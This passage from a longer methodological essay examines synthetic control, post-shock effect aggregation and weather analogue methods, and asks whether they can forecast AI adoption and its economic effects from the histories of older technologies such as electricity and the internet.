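| Matrix completion | −20.2 | 11.5 |
| Synthetic control | −19.6 | 9.9 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −15.6 | 8.4 |
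| Synthetic control with an intercept | −11.1 | 9.5 |

(Matrix completion fits a factor model to the whole table of states and years and uses it to fill in California's missing figures.) These estimates are averages for 1989 to 2000, so they are not comparable with the 26 packs that Abadie and colleagues estimated for 2000 alone. An independent program, documented in mlsynth's *SDID*, reproduces the −15.6 estimate.

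The difference-in-differences estimate is probably too large, because cigarette sales in California and the other states weren't moving in parallel before 1989. Arkhangelsky and colleagues argue that their method is often more credible than synthetic control when the two disagree. The California data can't test that claim, because nobody knows the true effect and the two estimates differ by only four packs, less than half of either method's standard error. Their estimate also depends on the settings. In a 2020 draft, they used a $\zeta$ a little over half as large and got −13.4.

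Nearly all the time weight goes to 1986, 1987 and 1988 (0.37, 0.21 and 0.43), according to an interactive tutorial that shares the paper's title, *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences*. The other sixteen years help determine the donor weights but barely affect the size of the gap.

A better test uses data where the true effect is known. Arkhangelsky and colleagues simulated women's wages in the 50 states, based on surveys from 1979 to 2019. They assigned an imaginary policy with no effect to up to ten states, favoring those that resembled states with minimum wage laws. Over 1,000 runs, the typical error was 0.028 standard deviations for their method, 0.037 for synthetic control and 0.049 for difference-in-differences.

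That advantage shrank when the task was closer to a one-off forecast. With one state and one later year, the errors were 0.112, 0.124 and 0.153, and matrix completion did slightly better than all three at 0.108. Synthetic control also had a smaller error than the new method (0.023 against 0.028) when the simulated states had no lasting differences in level for an intercept to absorb. In a second set of simulations, based on the GDP of 111 countries, difference-in-differences did much worse (0.197, against 0.031 for the new method and 0.038 for synthetic control) because countries' trends diverge more than those of American states.

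Adding an intercept assumes that the gap between AI and the weighted mix of older technologies stays constant, and whether it does depends on the scale. Suppose AI adoption is 20 percentage points higher than the mix's adoption at the same age. If the mix later reached 90% of the population, the forecast for AI would be 110%. A forecaster can avoid this by using a transformed scale such as log-odds, but a constant gap on that scale is a different assumption and gives different forecasts.

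### Choosing among similar donors

When there are too many donors, the usual remedy is to screen them before computing the weights. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* reviews two recent procedures that do this, both of which loosen the constraints on the weights. ClusterSC groups donors by the shape of their histories, keeps the group most like the target, and fits the weights without restrictions. fPCA-SYNTH also groups donors first, but it requires the weights to be non-negative, though not to sum to one. Neither procedure guarantees that the forecast stays within the range of the donors.

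The paper proposes a model that chooses the donors and their weights together and keeps the standard rules. Each donor is either included or excluded, and the included donors share the weight. The analyst starts with prior probabilities for which donors are included and how much weight each gets, then updates them on the target's history to get a probability for each set of donors and for the weights within it. In simulations, the model was better at finding the right donors and weights when the pool contained irrelevant or weakly related cases, and it remained competitive when every donor belonged in the mix. A proof shows that the model eventually settles on the right set, but only under simplified assumptions about the data before the event.

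Zhang, Chung and Talebpour (2026), in *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy*, address near-duplicates. If two donors have almost the same history, shifting weight from one to the other hardly affects the match, so a little noise can change the weights a lot. They link each donor to the ones most like it and add a penalty for giving linked donors different weights:

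$$\sum_{\text{linked } j,k}\left(\frac{w_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}-\frac{w_k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^2 ,$$

where $d_j$ is the number of donors linked to donor $j$. The telegraph and the telephone, if linked, would get similar weights instead of one taking nearly everything. A second penalty pushes small weights to zero, and the rule that weights sum to one becomes a preference.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial donors in ten clusters, with 50 periods before an event whose true effect was 2.0. The average estimate was about 1.67, with a variance of 0.19. Without the penalty on linked donors, the average estimate was close to zero (0.07), and without the push towards zero, the variance rose to about 20. The test favors the method because they built the target from donors in a single cluster.

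The California results are less persuasive. The method reduced the typical miss before the programme from 1.66 packs to 0.09, but with 38 active donors and fewer than 20 yearly figures, a close fit was easy to get. One of the paper's three tests of success is whether a method keeps at least 95% of the effect that standard synthetic control finds, which rewards agreement with an estimate that may be wrong. The comparison with other methods also looks unreliable, because the penalized method's figures are identical to standard synthetic control's, and the effect for synthetic difference-in-differences is 17.6 packs instead of the published 15.6.

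Zhang and colleagues also studied 50 traffic events, with 300 donors for each, to see whether the sight of a self-driving car changes how people follow the car ahead. The new method again fit the earlier data far better than standard synthetic control, but so did the augmented method. The researchers count a larger estimated effect in a method's favor, although nobody knows the true effect.

### Trends that match by chance

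In the factor model, a long match is good evidence because noise averages out over time, but this only works if the noise fades. In a random walk, noise accumulates because each period's shock permanently shifts the level, so the series wanders. Liu and Xu (2026), in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method*, warn that a mix of donors can follow a wandering target closely for years by coincidence.

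A longer history doesn't remove chance correlations between series that drift. The typical correlation between two unrelated random walks is about 0.5 after either 50 or 5,000 periods, whereas for unrelated noise that doesn't persist from one period to the next, it falls from about 0.14 to 0.014. Donors that happen to drift in the same direction as the target therefore get weight that should go to donors that really resemble it. The augmented and difference-in-differences versions have the same distortion because they start from weights that match the raw history.

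Analysts often match on year-to-year changes to remove accidental shared trends, but this also discards most of the information in real ones. If West Germany and Austria grew together for decades because they sold to the same markets, that shared growth is a good reason to give Austria weight.

Liu and Xu's method is a compromise between matching levels and matching changes. It fits the donor weights together with a smooth curve for whatever part of the target's history the donors can't reproduce. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the curve's stiffness. At 1, the curve is a constant or a straight line, and the method reduces to synthetic control with an intercept or a linear trend. At 0, the curve can bend freely, and the weights match only changes. To choose the setting, the analyst repeatedly fits the model to the early part of the history and predicts the next stretch, then keeps the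 setting with the smallest errors. The final estimate adds a forecast of the curve to the weighted donors.

In simulations, the method did well whether the trends were mostly shared or mostly accidental, while methods that always match levels or always match changes could fail in one of the two situations. Liu and Xu also applied it to Hong Kong's GDP per head around the 1997 handover to China. It selected an intermediate setting, spread the weight over many donors, and predicted held-out years more accurately than the other methods they compared. The drawback is that it requires a second forecast, because someone still has to extend the smooth curve into the future using only the target's own history.

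### With ten donors and a short history

A forecaster who compares AI with older technologies might have about ten donors, half a dozen attributes and three or four years of data on AI's spread. She can still use the penalized method, because it needs only attributes. To choose λ, she can predict each donor from the other nine and see which value gives the smallest errors. Ten errors are too few to determine λ precisely, so she should report the forecast for several values, as in the homeowner's table.

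An intercept is also feasible because it adds only one number to estimate, although the average gap over three or four noisy years is a rough guide to a lasting gap. Time weights are more doubtful. With four years of history, they require estimating four numbers (three free weights and a constant) from ten donors, and a plain average of the years may work as well.

The augmented method is riskier with so few cases. A linear model with six attributes has seven coefficients, so ten donors leave only three degrees of freedom for checking its fit. Ridge regression makes the estimates more stable by shrinking the correction, but ten donors give little evidence of how much to shrink it. The augmented method is more useful here as a warning. A large correction to the forecast means that most of the forecast comes from the model's slopes, not from the record of any past technology.

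Bayesian donor selection can run on ten donors, but they form 1,023 possible sets, and four yearly figures provide little basis for choosing among them, so the answer would depend mainly on the prior probabilities. The graph penalty solves a problem that arises in pools of dozens or hundreds of donors. With ten, the forecaster can spot the telegraph and the telephone herself and treat them as one case.

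Matrix completion and the harmonic method need long panels, and AI's record is only four years long. The harmonic method has to fit, predict and refit over successive stretches of the target's history, and four years don't contain enough stretches. Four years are also too few for any other method to tell a shared trend from an accidental one. Nearly every successful technology's adoption curve rises in its early years, so a close fit between a mix of old curves and AI's first four years is weak evidence that the mix will track the fifth.

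## Can a method built to look back be used to forecast?

In policy studies, the donors and the target are observed over the same years. A mix of older technologies would lack this overlap even if it did resemble AI. Electricity and the telephone spread long ago, so their histories can't show the effects of any recessions or wars in the 2030s.

### Lining up cases by age

A forecaster can still use event time and count years from each technology's own starting date. The factor model makes the cost of this clear. Suppose technology $j$ started in year $c_j$, and its outcome at age $s$ has one part that depends on its age and another that depends on the calendar year:

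$$Y_j(s)=\lambda_s\mu_j+\delta_{c_j+s}+\varepsilon_j(s).$$

The difference between the target and the mix is then

$$\lambda_s\Big(\mu_1-\sum_j w_j\mu_j\Big)+\Big(\delta_{c_1+s}-\sum_j w_j\,\delta_{c_j+s}\Big)+\text{noise}.$$

In a policy study, every case is observed in the same year, so the second bracket is zero. In event time, however, each donor's data include the shocks of its own era. The Great Depression began more than fifty years after the invention of the telephone, but only about ten years after regular radio broadcasts started. A mix that is half radio would therefore add half of the Depression's effect on radio to the forecast for AI's tenth year. These shocks would largely average out over dozens of donors from different eras, but not over three or four. They can also distort the weights, because a donor may match AI's early years only because of a boom during its own.

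The forecast also depends on when AI is said to have started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older technology had reached 35% of households in its fourth year, 50% in its fifth, 75% in its seventh and 80% in its eighth. If AI started with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it is now in its fourth year, and the forecast for next year would be a rise of 15 percentage points. If it started with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model released in June 2020, it is in its seventh year, and the forecast would be a rise of 5 points.

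Technologies aligned by starting date can still progress at different speeds. If radio took ten years to go through stages that AI goes through in four, the two are at different stages four years after their starting dates. The forecaster could instead count from the year each technology reached, say, 10% of households, but this aligns the curves at only one point.

*Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time* (2021) warns that synthetic control typically fails when data from different cases are not aligned in time or are measured at irregular intervals, and that discarding or interpolating data only partly fixes the problem. It also questions whether one fixed set of weights can stay valid over time, since the relationship between two cases may change.

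Event time works well in cricket. *mRSC* (Amjad, Misra and colleagues, 2019) forecasts the rest of a team's innings (its turn to bat) from past innings. In the one-day game an innings lasts at most 300 balls, so the ball number serves as event time. The method weights past innings, allowing negative weights, so that their combination tracks the target's runs and lost batters over the first 180 balls, then applies the same weights to the remaining 120. Across about 750 innings, the median error was 2.7% for forecasts 30 balls ahead and 5.1% for those 120 balls ahead. Using only the same team's past innings made the forecasts worse.

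But cricket is much easier to forecast than technology. There were about 2,400 donor innings, all in the same format, and 60% of each innings being forecast was already over. The donor pool also appears to include innings played after the one being forecast, because 2,400 is about the number of first innings in the whole dataset, which runs to 2017.

A more transferable idea is to match on several measures at once when the history is short. Amjad and colleagues tested this on weekly sales at Walmart. With 15 weeks of data on one store, matching several departments together cut the mean squared error in later weeks by a factor of four to seven compared with matching each department separately, which predicted negative sales for one department. The advantage was much smaller with 108 weeks of data. Someone with four yearly figures each for AI's adoption, price and revenue could treat them as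 twelve figures, provided the same donor weights suit all three measures. However, the Walmart test doesn't show that event time works, because it used the other stores' sales from the same weeks it was predicting.

### Averaging effects instead of outcomes

Another approach is to take from each donor only the change that its event caused, and leave the rest of its history behind. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, developed this for a series that has just had a shock whose result nobody has seen yet. They describe each series by

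$$Y_{jt}=\eta_j+\phi_jY_{j,t-1}+\theta_jx_{jt}+\alpha_jD_{jt}+\varepsilon_{jt}.$$

The outcome depends on a constant, its own previous value and some attributes $x_{jt}$. $D_{jt}$ is 1 in the first period after the shock and 0 in every other period, so $\alpha_j$ is the size of the shock's effect. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate $\alpha_j$ in each past episode, using data from before and after its shock.
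2. Average these effects, using donor weights.
3. Forecast the target from its own history, as if there had been no shock. This is the baseline forecast.
4. Add the average effect to the baseline.

Standard synthetic control averages the donors' outcomes, whereas this method averages their effects and adds the result to the target's own baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that productivity grew by 3.0% a year during the electricity era and would have grown by 2.2% without electricity. During the internet era it grew by 1.8% and would have grown by 1.4% without the internet. The outcomes average 2.4%. The effects average 0.6 points, so if growth without AI would be 1.0%, the forecast is 1.6%. Averaging the outcomes gives a higher figure because it includes the faster underlying growth of earlier eras.

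Lin and Eck consider three kinds of weights. Equal weights give the plain average of the effects. Inverse-variance weights favor the donors with the most precisely estimated effects, which is useful when some records are much longer or less noisy than others. But they ignore resemblance to the target, so a well-documented technology would get a large weight even if it had little in common with AI. Similarity weights match the target's attributes, as in standard synthetic control.

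### When the adjustment helps

Suppose that every effect, including the target's, comes from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_\alpha^2$. Ignoring the shock adds $\mu^2+\sigma_\alpha^2$ to the expected squared error of the forecast. If the forecaster adds an estimate $\hat\alpha$ that is right on average, the shock contributes $\text{Var}(\hat\alpha)+\sigma_\alpha^2$ instead. The adjustment therefore helps when

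$$\text{Var}(\hat\alpha)=\sum_j w_j^2\,(\sigma_\alpha^2+\tau_j^2)<\mu^2,$$

where $\tau_j^2$ is the variance of the error in estimating donor $j$'s effect. With $n$ equally weighted donors and the same $\tau^2$ for each, the variance is $(\sigma_\alpha^2+\tau^2)/n$. (The preprint divides $\sigma_\alpha^2$ by $n^2$ in this case, but its own formula for weighted donors implies $n$.)

With five equally weighted donors, $\sigma_\alpha^2=16$ and $\tau^2=1$, the estimate has a variance of 3.4. If the average effect is 5, the adjustment reduces the expected squared error from 41 to 19.4. If the average effect is only 1, the adjustment increases it from 17 to 19.4. Adding donors can't bring the expected squared error below 16, because the target's effect would still differ from the average even if we knew the average exactly.

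Similarity weights usually make the estimate less stable than equal weights do. If two of the five donors get all the weight, in shares of 0.637 and 0.363, the variance rises from 3.4 to about 9.1. Similarity weights can still be worthwhile if the effects depend on the attributes. Lin and Eck show that when this dependence is linear and the match is exact, similarity weights are right on average, while equal weights generally aren't. In this example, similarity weights would do better only if equal weights were off by more than about 2.4 on average.

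Nobody knows $\mu$ or these variances in practice. Lin and Eck estimate them by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many artificial datasets made by reshuffling the model's errors (and, in one version, redrawing the donors). The forecaster uses these estimates to decide whether to adjust. To test how reliable that decision is, Lin and Eck treat each donor in turn as the target and use the other donors to decide whether an adjustment would help. Since they know what happened to each donor, they can count how often the decision was right.

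They tested the procedure on simulated data in which the average effect was about 52. With ten donors whose effects varied little ($\sigma_\alpha=5$), the decision was right about 91% of the time, and the adjustment reduced the average miss from 48 to about 20. When the effects varied a lot ($\sigma_\alpha=100$), the decision was right only about half the time. The average miss was then 79 without an adjustment, 72 with equal weights and 89 with similarity weights, but these differences are small given only 30 simulated datasets. Adding donors made the decisions more reliable but did not clearly make the forecasts more accurate.

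### ConocoPhillips in March 2020

Over the weekend of 7–8 March 2020, Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC began a price war, and several American states declared emergencies over the coronavirus. Lin and Eck asked what share price a forecaster with data up to Friday could have predicted for the oil company ConocoPhillips on Monday. Wang and Eck (2026) repeat the exercise in *postshock* with an R package.

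The donors are five earlier shocks to the same company's shares. Four are from the 2008 financial crisis, and one followed an OPEC decision in November 2014. The attributes are the S&P 500 stock index, the oil price, the value of the dollar, the interest rate on Treasury bills and an index of expected market volatility. The similarity weights are 0.637 on the 2014 shock, 0.363 on the shock of 29 September 2008 and zero on the other three.

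| Forecast for 9 March 2020 | Price ($) | Miss ($) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 44.734 | 10.664 |
| Equal weights | 39.750 | 5.680 |
| Similarity weights | 39.111 | 5.041 |
| Two pools, effects added | 33.176 | 0.894 |
| Two pools, 90% of each effect | 34.331 | 0.261 |
| Actual price | 34.070 | |

Averaging past shocks roughly halves the forecast error, whether the weights are equal or based on similarity. The 2020 analysis, which used a slightly different baseline model, gave the 2014 shock a similarity weight of 0.727. Equal weights did marginally better in that analysis, with an error of $5.32 compared with $5.39 for similarity weights. The similarity-weighted attributes also matched the target's poorly, typically differing by about 1.5 standard deviations, so the guarantee that similarity weights are right on average doesn't apply.

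Weighting couldn't have closed the rest of the gap. The largest of the five past effects in the 2020 analysis was a fall of $7.06, but the price ended almost $10 below the baseline. This shock was by far the largest the company's shares had ever had, so no average of earlier shocks could have matched it.

The two closest forecasts got past this limit by adding effects. Wang and Eck put the 2014 shock in one pool, for disruptions to oil supply, and the 2008 shocks in another, for falling demand and financial stress. They then added the two pools' effects, reasoning that both kinds of shock had hit at once. That view was reasonable that weekend. But the 2020 paper adds effects only after reporting that the averages fell short, and the analysts chose the 90% in the best forecast rather than estimating it. A forecaster who expects AI to do what both electricity and the internet did would likewise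 add their effects, and get a much bigger number than the average.

The package's second example shows how much the donor pool matters. Wang and Eck forecast the volatility of IYG, a fund of American financial shares, on the day after the 2016 presidential election. Volatility, measured as the squared daily return, was 1.75 (all figures are in thousandths), while the baseline forecast was 0.07. The similarity-weighted forecast was 0.23 with the three previous presidential elections as donors, 1.52 with the 2012 election and two episodes from Britain's Brexit referendum, and 0.78 with all six donors. Equal weights did better than similarity weights in two of the three pools. Many forecasters would have picked the previous elections as donors, but that pool gave the worst result of the three.

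The third example is a forecast of Apple's share price on 11 November 2020. It was off by $3.44 with no adjustment, $2.56 with equal weights and $2.36 with similarity weights.

Wang and Eck don't claim that these three examples prove the method works. Each has a single target date, and they ran all three after the outcome was known. They also report that an adjustment that improves one baseline forecast may not improve another, and that a close match on measured attributes doesn't guarantee that the shocks worked the same way. They recommend repeating the forecast from many starting points before trusting it.

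### What a technology forecast would have to supply

An overnight shock to a share price has an exact date and shows its effect the next day, but a technology's effects build up over decades. The package adds the same amount to the forecast for every future period, which would mean that AI changes the economy as much in its first year as in its thirtieth. A technology forecaster would have to estimate each donor technology's effect at each age, average the effects at each age across the donors, and choose a starting date for AI to determine its age.

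She would also need a baseline forecast of the world without AI. For ConocoPhillips, this meant predicting one day ahead from thirty days of prices, but for AI it means predicting decades of economic growth, and the error could easily be larger than AI's effect. Measuring each donor's effect also requires estimating what would have happened without it. Synthetic control could do this for electricity using similar countries that went without electricity for decades, but most countries that did were much poorer. Errors in these estimates raise $\tau_j^2$, and with it the chance that the adjustment makes the forecast worse.

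Finally, the donors' effects and AI's have to come from a common distribution, an assumption that Lin and Eck admit is hard to verify. At a minimum, the effects have to be in the same units, because electricity's effect on growth can't be averaged with nuclear weapons' effect on the risk of war. The donors also have to be a fair sample. People compare AI with electricity and the internet because those technologies turned out to matter, and a pool of famous successes will overstate the average effect of technologies that looked promising at the same age. The method further assumes that the donors are independent of the target, which is doubtful because AI runs on electricity and is trained on text from the internet.

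Suppose all of this could be settled, and three past technologies had raised yearly growth by 0.8, 0.4 and 0 percentage points. The average and standard deviation are both 0.4. If we take those figures at face value, the variance of the average is about 0.05, well below $\mu^2=0.16$, so the adjusted forecast should beat one that ignores AI. But even with a perfect baseline, the adjusted forecast's typical error would be about 0.46 points, which is larger than the 0.4-point effect it predicts.

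## What did weather forecasters learn from combining past analogues?

Weather forecasters have long used past cases to make predictions, and they can check a forecast within days. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) describes how forecasters before the First World War relied mainly on their memory of similar weather maps. An *analogue* is a past case used to predict a present one because the two are similar. The simplest method is to find the past day most like today and predict that tomorrow will be like the day that followed it.

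### Lorenz's search for a match

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched for pairs of days from different years with nearly identical weather, mainly to find out how fast small differences in the weather grow. He could treat one day as the other plus a small error and watch the error grow. He had five years of twice-daily records for the Northern Hemisphere, giving the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, an MIT thesis he supervised, the records covered 1963 to 1967 and gave him more than 400,000 pairs to compare. Even for the closest pair, the difference was more than half the average difference between pairs.

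Lorenz concluded that there were "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", as quoted in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021). He expected large differences to grow more slowly than small ones, so mediocre analogues couldn't show him directly how small errors grow. They were also of little use for forecasting.

### Why a good match takes so long to appear

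Would more years of data have helped? In 1994 Huug van den Dool, of the US government's Climate Prediction Center, worked out how many. Platzer and colleagues restate his argument. Suppose the weather varies along $D$ independent dimensions, and two randomly chosen states have a probability $\alpha$ of being close enough on any one of them. They then match on all the dimensions with probability $\alpha^D$. A library of $L$ independent past states contains at least one match with probability

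$$1-(1-\alpha^D)^L .$$

For a 95% chance of a match, the library needs about $3/\alpha^D$ states. If $\alpha$ is one tenth and each day counts as an independent state, this gives:

| Independent dimensions | Past states needed | Length of record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 5 | 300,000 | 820 years |
| 10 | 30 billion | 82 million years |

Each extra dimension multiplies the years of records needed to find a good match by ten. Van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two atmospheric states that match, to within observational error, over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. In the table's terms, that is about 32 dimensions. With 10 to 100 years of data, a forecaster can expect a good match only over a small area, or on two or three large-scale patterns.

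The same reasoning shows that a bigger library helps little when there are many dimensions. Platzer and colleagues derive that the typical distance to the $k$-th closest past state is roughly $(k/L)^{1/D}$, where $L$ is the number of states in the library and $D$ is the number of dimensions. A thousand times as much data therefore cuts the distance to the closest match by about 90% in three dimensions, but by only about 20% in 30.

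In high dimensions, the closest match is also hardly better than the others. By their formulas, the 30th-best match is about six times as far away as the best one in two dimensions, but only 14% farther in 30. A forecaster who uses only the closest match in 30 dimensions therefore discards 29 others that are almost as similar. These figures are averages, and some weather states are much rarer than others, so their matches take longer to turn up.

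Cecconi and colleagues argue that the number of dimensions is a bigger obstacle to forecasting from analogues than chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences, which people often blame. Chaos limits how long a good match stays useful, but too many dimensions prevent forecasters from finding one at all. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a simple model of the atmosphere, both chaotic, one with 20 variables and one with 21. With their settings, the 21-variable version happens to move in only about three effective dimensions, and the 20-variable version in nearly seven. Among ten million past states, they could find matches about a hundred times closer in the 21-variable version. Tides also have few effective dimensions, and predicting them from past records works well.

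### Building an analogue instead of waiting for one

Van den Dool's way round the long wait was to combine past states that each resemble the present in part. A *natural analogue* is a single past state, while a *constructed analogue* is a weighted sum of past states that together resemble the present one. He used it to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. The procedure is:

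1. Describe the present state of the oceans by a short list of numbers, each an *anomaly*, or departure from the long-term average for that time of year.
2. Describe the same season in every past year in the same way.
3. Find the weights that make the sum of the past years as close as possible to the present.
4. Apply those weights to what happened next in each past year, such as the Pacific temperature six months later.

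The list has to be short, for the reason shown in the table. IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes a version with 20 numbers, which are the strengths of five recurring ocean temperature patterns in each of four consecutive seasons.

If $x_0$ is the present state and $x_j$ the state in past year $j$, the weights minimize

$$\Big\|x_0-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

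With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary least squares, which the Climate Prediction Center was using with 39 past years in the mid-1990s. The second term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Without it, weighted sums of 46 past years could match 20 numbers exactly in infinitely many ways, many of them with huge weights that cancel each other out. The forecast for any later time is $\sum_j w_jy_j$, where $y_j$ is what followed in year $j$.

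Here is an example with invented numbers and only two past years.

| | Pacific now (°C) | Atlantic now (°C) | Pacific six months later (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past year A | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Past year B | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Present | +1.0 | −0.3 | ? |

Weights of 1 on year A and −0.5 on year B reproduce the present exactly. Applying these weights to the last column gives a forecast of 0.5 + 0.3 = +0.8 °C, which is warmer than what followed either past year. With $\lambda=0.2$, the weights shrink to 0.78 and −0.45, the match becomes inexact, and the forecast drops to +0.66 °C.

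Negative weights, which synthetic control forbids, make more sense for the oceans because the data are anomalies, or departures from the average. If the signs of a cold Pacific year's anomalies are reversed, it looks like a warm year. If the ocean responds roughly linearly to small anomalies, then what followed the cold year, with its signs also reversed, is evidence about what follows a warm one. This is only an approximation, since the strongest warm events are bigger than the strongest cold ones.

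The weights don't have to sum to one either. If they are all close to zero, the forecast is close to the long-term average, which is a sensible prediction when the analogues aren't informative. A forecaster who wanted to shrink the weights on past technologies in the same way would first have to decide what the normal effect of a technology is.

### A regression in disguise

If the columns of $X$ are the past states and $Y$ is the row of their outcomes, the forecast is

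$$Y(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top x_0 \;=\; YX^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}x_0 .$$

A constructed analogue, which weights past years and adds up their outcomes, always gives the same forecast as a ridge regression, which estimates how much each measurement matters and applies those coefficients to the present. *Constructed Analogs and Linear Regression* shows this with forecasts of Pacific temperatures and finds that constructed analogues therefore overfit in the same way as regressions. As the number of predictors increases, the forecasts become erratic and inaccurate, even for the distant future.

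A constructed analogue is therefore a fitted rule, like the homeowner's straight line for house prices, and a forecaster needs many cases to estimate one. Peña and van den Dool (2008) had too little data when they used the same technique to weight the forecasts of several climate models in *Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression*, so they looked for ways to get more training data for each weight.

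### How good the El Niño forecasts were

Van den Dool (2003), in *Constructed Analogue (CA) Prediction of the Tropical Pacific SST*, published the weights behind one of these forecasts. He matched the state of the world's oceans over the year to November 2003 with a weighted sum of the 46 years from 1956 to 2001. The largest weights were 0.27 on 2001, 0.21 on 1987 and −0.17 on 2000. Every year got some weight, and 20 of the 46 weights were negative. The weights add up to only 0.37, while their absolute values add up to 3.31, so much of the positive and negative weight cancels out. A reader can judge whether each of the five countries in the German mix belongs there, but nobody can do the same for 46 years with mixed signs.

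The forecast was that the Pacific, then about 0.5 °C warmer than average, would return to average in spring 2004 and turn colder than average later that year. Instead it stayed warm, and a weak El Niño developed in the second half of that year.

One miss is weak evidence about a method that issues forecasts every month. To estimate its usual accuracy, van den Dool left out each past year in turn, forecast it from the others and compared the result with what happened. For 2004 he expected a correlation of at least 0.5 between forecasts and outcomes. At 0.5, a forecast accounts for about a quarter of the variation in Pacific temperatures. Accuracy depended on the season and on how far ahead the forecast was. Late autumn and winter were the easiest to forecast, and summer was the hardest.

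Van den Dool cites comparisons from the 1990s in which constructed analogues did about as well as other statistical methods and as physical models of the ocean and atmosphere. In an evaluation covering 1996 to 1998, constructed analogues were among the three best statistical methods. CLIPER, which uses only the usual seasonal cycle and the persistence of current conditions, was also among the three, so it is unclear how much the search for similar years contributed.

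Later results were mixed. By van den Dool's own account, the method did very well on the long cold event of 1998 to 2001, did poorly on the warm event that began in 2002, at least six months ahead, and was mediocre in 2003. He deserves credit for reporting the failures, but he was judging his own method, and El Niño events are rare enough that a few years of good or bad results could be luck.

Natural analogues do worse at this task. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, on the US government's climate.gov site, describes a forecast made from the six past years most like the present one. Those six years then developed very differently, and according to the article, a more sophisticated way of choosing them would probably have left nearly as much disagreement. Any rule for choosing similar years ignores something relevant, and small differences between years soon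 grow large.

In 1994 van den Dool used pressure patterns high in the atmosphere to estimate the weather on the ground in the United States at the same moment, and constructed analogues were clearly better than natural ones. This is the clearest evidence of their advantage, but the task is easier than forecasting because the analogue has no time to diverge from the real atmosphere. He expected the advantage to carry over to forecasting, provided that adding up past states didn't distort the physics too much.

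### Filling in local detail

This easier task has a practical use in downscaling, which adds local detail to the output of a global climate model. The model produces one temperature and one rainfall figure for a square that can be more than 100 km across, while a water manager needs figures for a single valley. In 2008 Hugo Hidalgo, Michael Dettinger and Daniel Cayan used constructed analogues to fill in the detail. For each day in the model's output, they found the 30 most similar days in the historical record, comparing them at the model's coarse resolution. They computed the weighted mix of those days that best reproduced the model's day, then applied the same weights to the detailed maps of the 30 days.

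This keeps much of the real geography, such as wet mountain slopes and dry valleys behind them. But averaging 30 days smooths out the weather. If a storm hit a different valley on each of the 30 days, the average shows light rain in all 30 valleys and no storm. The method therefore produced too many days of light rain and underestimated extremes.

David Pierce and colleagues reduced the averaging in 2014 with a method called localized constructed analogues. It also starts with a set of days that match the model over a wide region, but for each small grid cell it uses only the day from that set that matches best nearby. It averages days only where neighbouring cells use different ones, to avoid sharp edges on the map. The results had more realistic extremes and fewer days of drizzle, but the method required more computing. A forecaster who blends past technologies would have the same problem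 with averaging. If each technology changed suddenly but at a different age, the blend would show a gradual change that none of them went through.

### Keeping the matches separate

A forecaster can also use several analogues without averaging them. AtmoSwing's *Some analog methods* describes a rainfall method in which the forecaster picks the past days whose pressure maps are most like the target day's and treats the rainfall on each as one possible outcome. If it stayed dry on 12 of 40 similar days, the chance of a dry day is 30%. Van den Dool found that in small-area forecasts, disagreement among the analogues was also a very good predictor of the forecast's accuracy.

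Luca Delle Monache and colleagues combined this idea with a physical weather model in 2013 and called the result an analog ensemble. They search for past forecasts that resemble the current one, made by the same model for the same place and the same number of hours ahead, rather than for past weather that resembles today's. They then collect the weather that followed each forecast. If the model predicted 10 metres per second on twenty earlier occasions and the wind was usually closer to 8, the new forecast is centred near 8, with a spread that reflects how much the wind varied across those occasions.

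Forecasters tested the analogue method on wind and temperature forecasts up to 48 hours ahead at 550 American weather stations in the spring and summer of 2011. It did as well as or better than statistical corrections applied to the same physical model and to a set of 21 model runs, even though the 21 runs take far more computing. It needed only 12 to 15 months of past forecasts, because each search matched just a few variables at one place and the analogues only had to correct the physical model's errors.

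### Borrowing a longer past

The real climate has only one history, so Fernandez and Barnes (2025), in *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework*, look for analogues in simulated climates. They use a library of more than 100,000 yearly states from 29 climate models to predict temperatures one to ten years ahead in five regions, including the Amazon and northern Europe. The analogues can come from any simulated year, so a match for the present might come from the 2040s in one simulation. Event time similarly lets a forecaster compare technologies from different eras.

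Fernandez and Barnes trained a small neural network on pairs of simulated states to decide which parts of the world matter for a match. The network learned a map that gives more weight to places where differences between two states tend to be followed by differences in the target region's temperatures. These weights serve the same purpose as the attribute importances $V$ in synthetic control. The network put more weight on oceans than on land, and for longer forecasts it put more weight on places far from the target region. Fernandez and Barnes also required the previous two years to match, to exclude states that look alike by chance but are heading in different directions. They used what followed the 30 best matches as the forecast.

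They scored the forecasts against observed temperatures from 1931 to 2023. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that does no better than assuming a repeat of the previous 30 years scores 0.

| Method | Score for the average forecast | Score for the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Analogues, learned weights | 0.256 | 0.128 |
| Analogues, whole globe weighted equally | 0.251 | 0.107 |
| Analogues, target region only | 0.152 | 0.087 |
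| All simulations of the year in question | 0.337 | −0.221 |

The learned weights barely improved the average forecast compared with weighting the whole globe equally. Matching on the target region alone was clearly worse. Averaging every simulation of the year in question, without choosing analogues, gave the best average forecast because it captures the warming trend well. The analogues gave a better picture of the uncertainty, however, because the full set of simulations was spread too widely.

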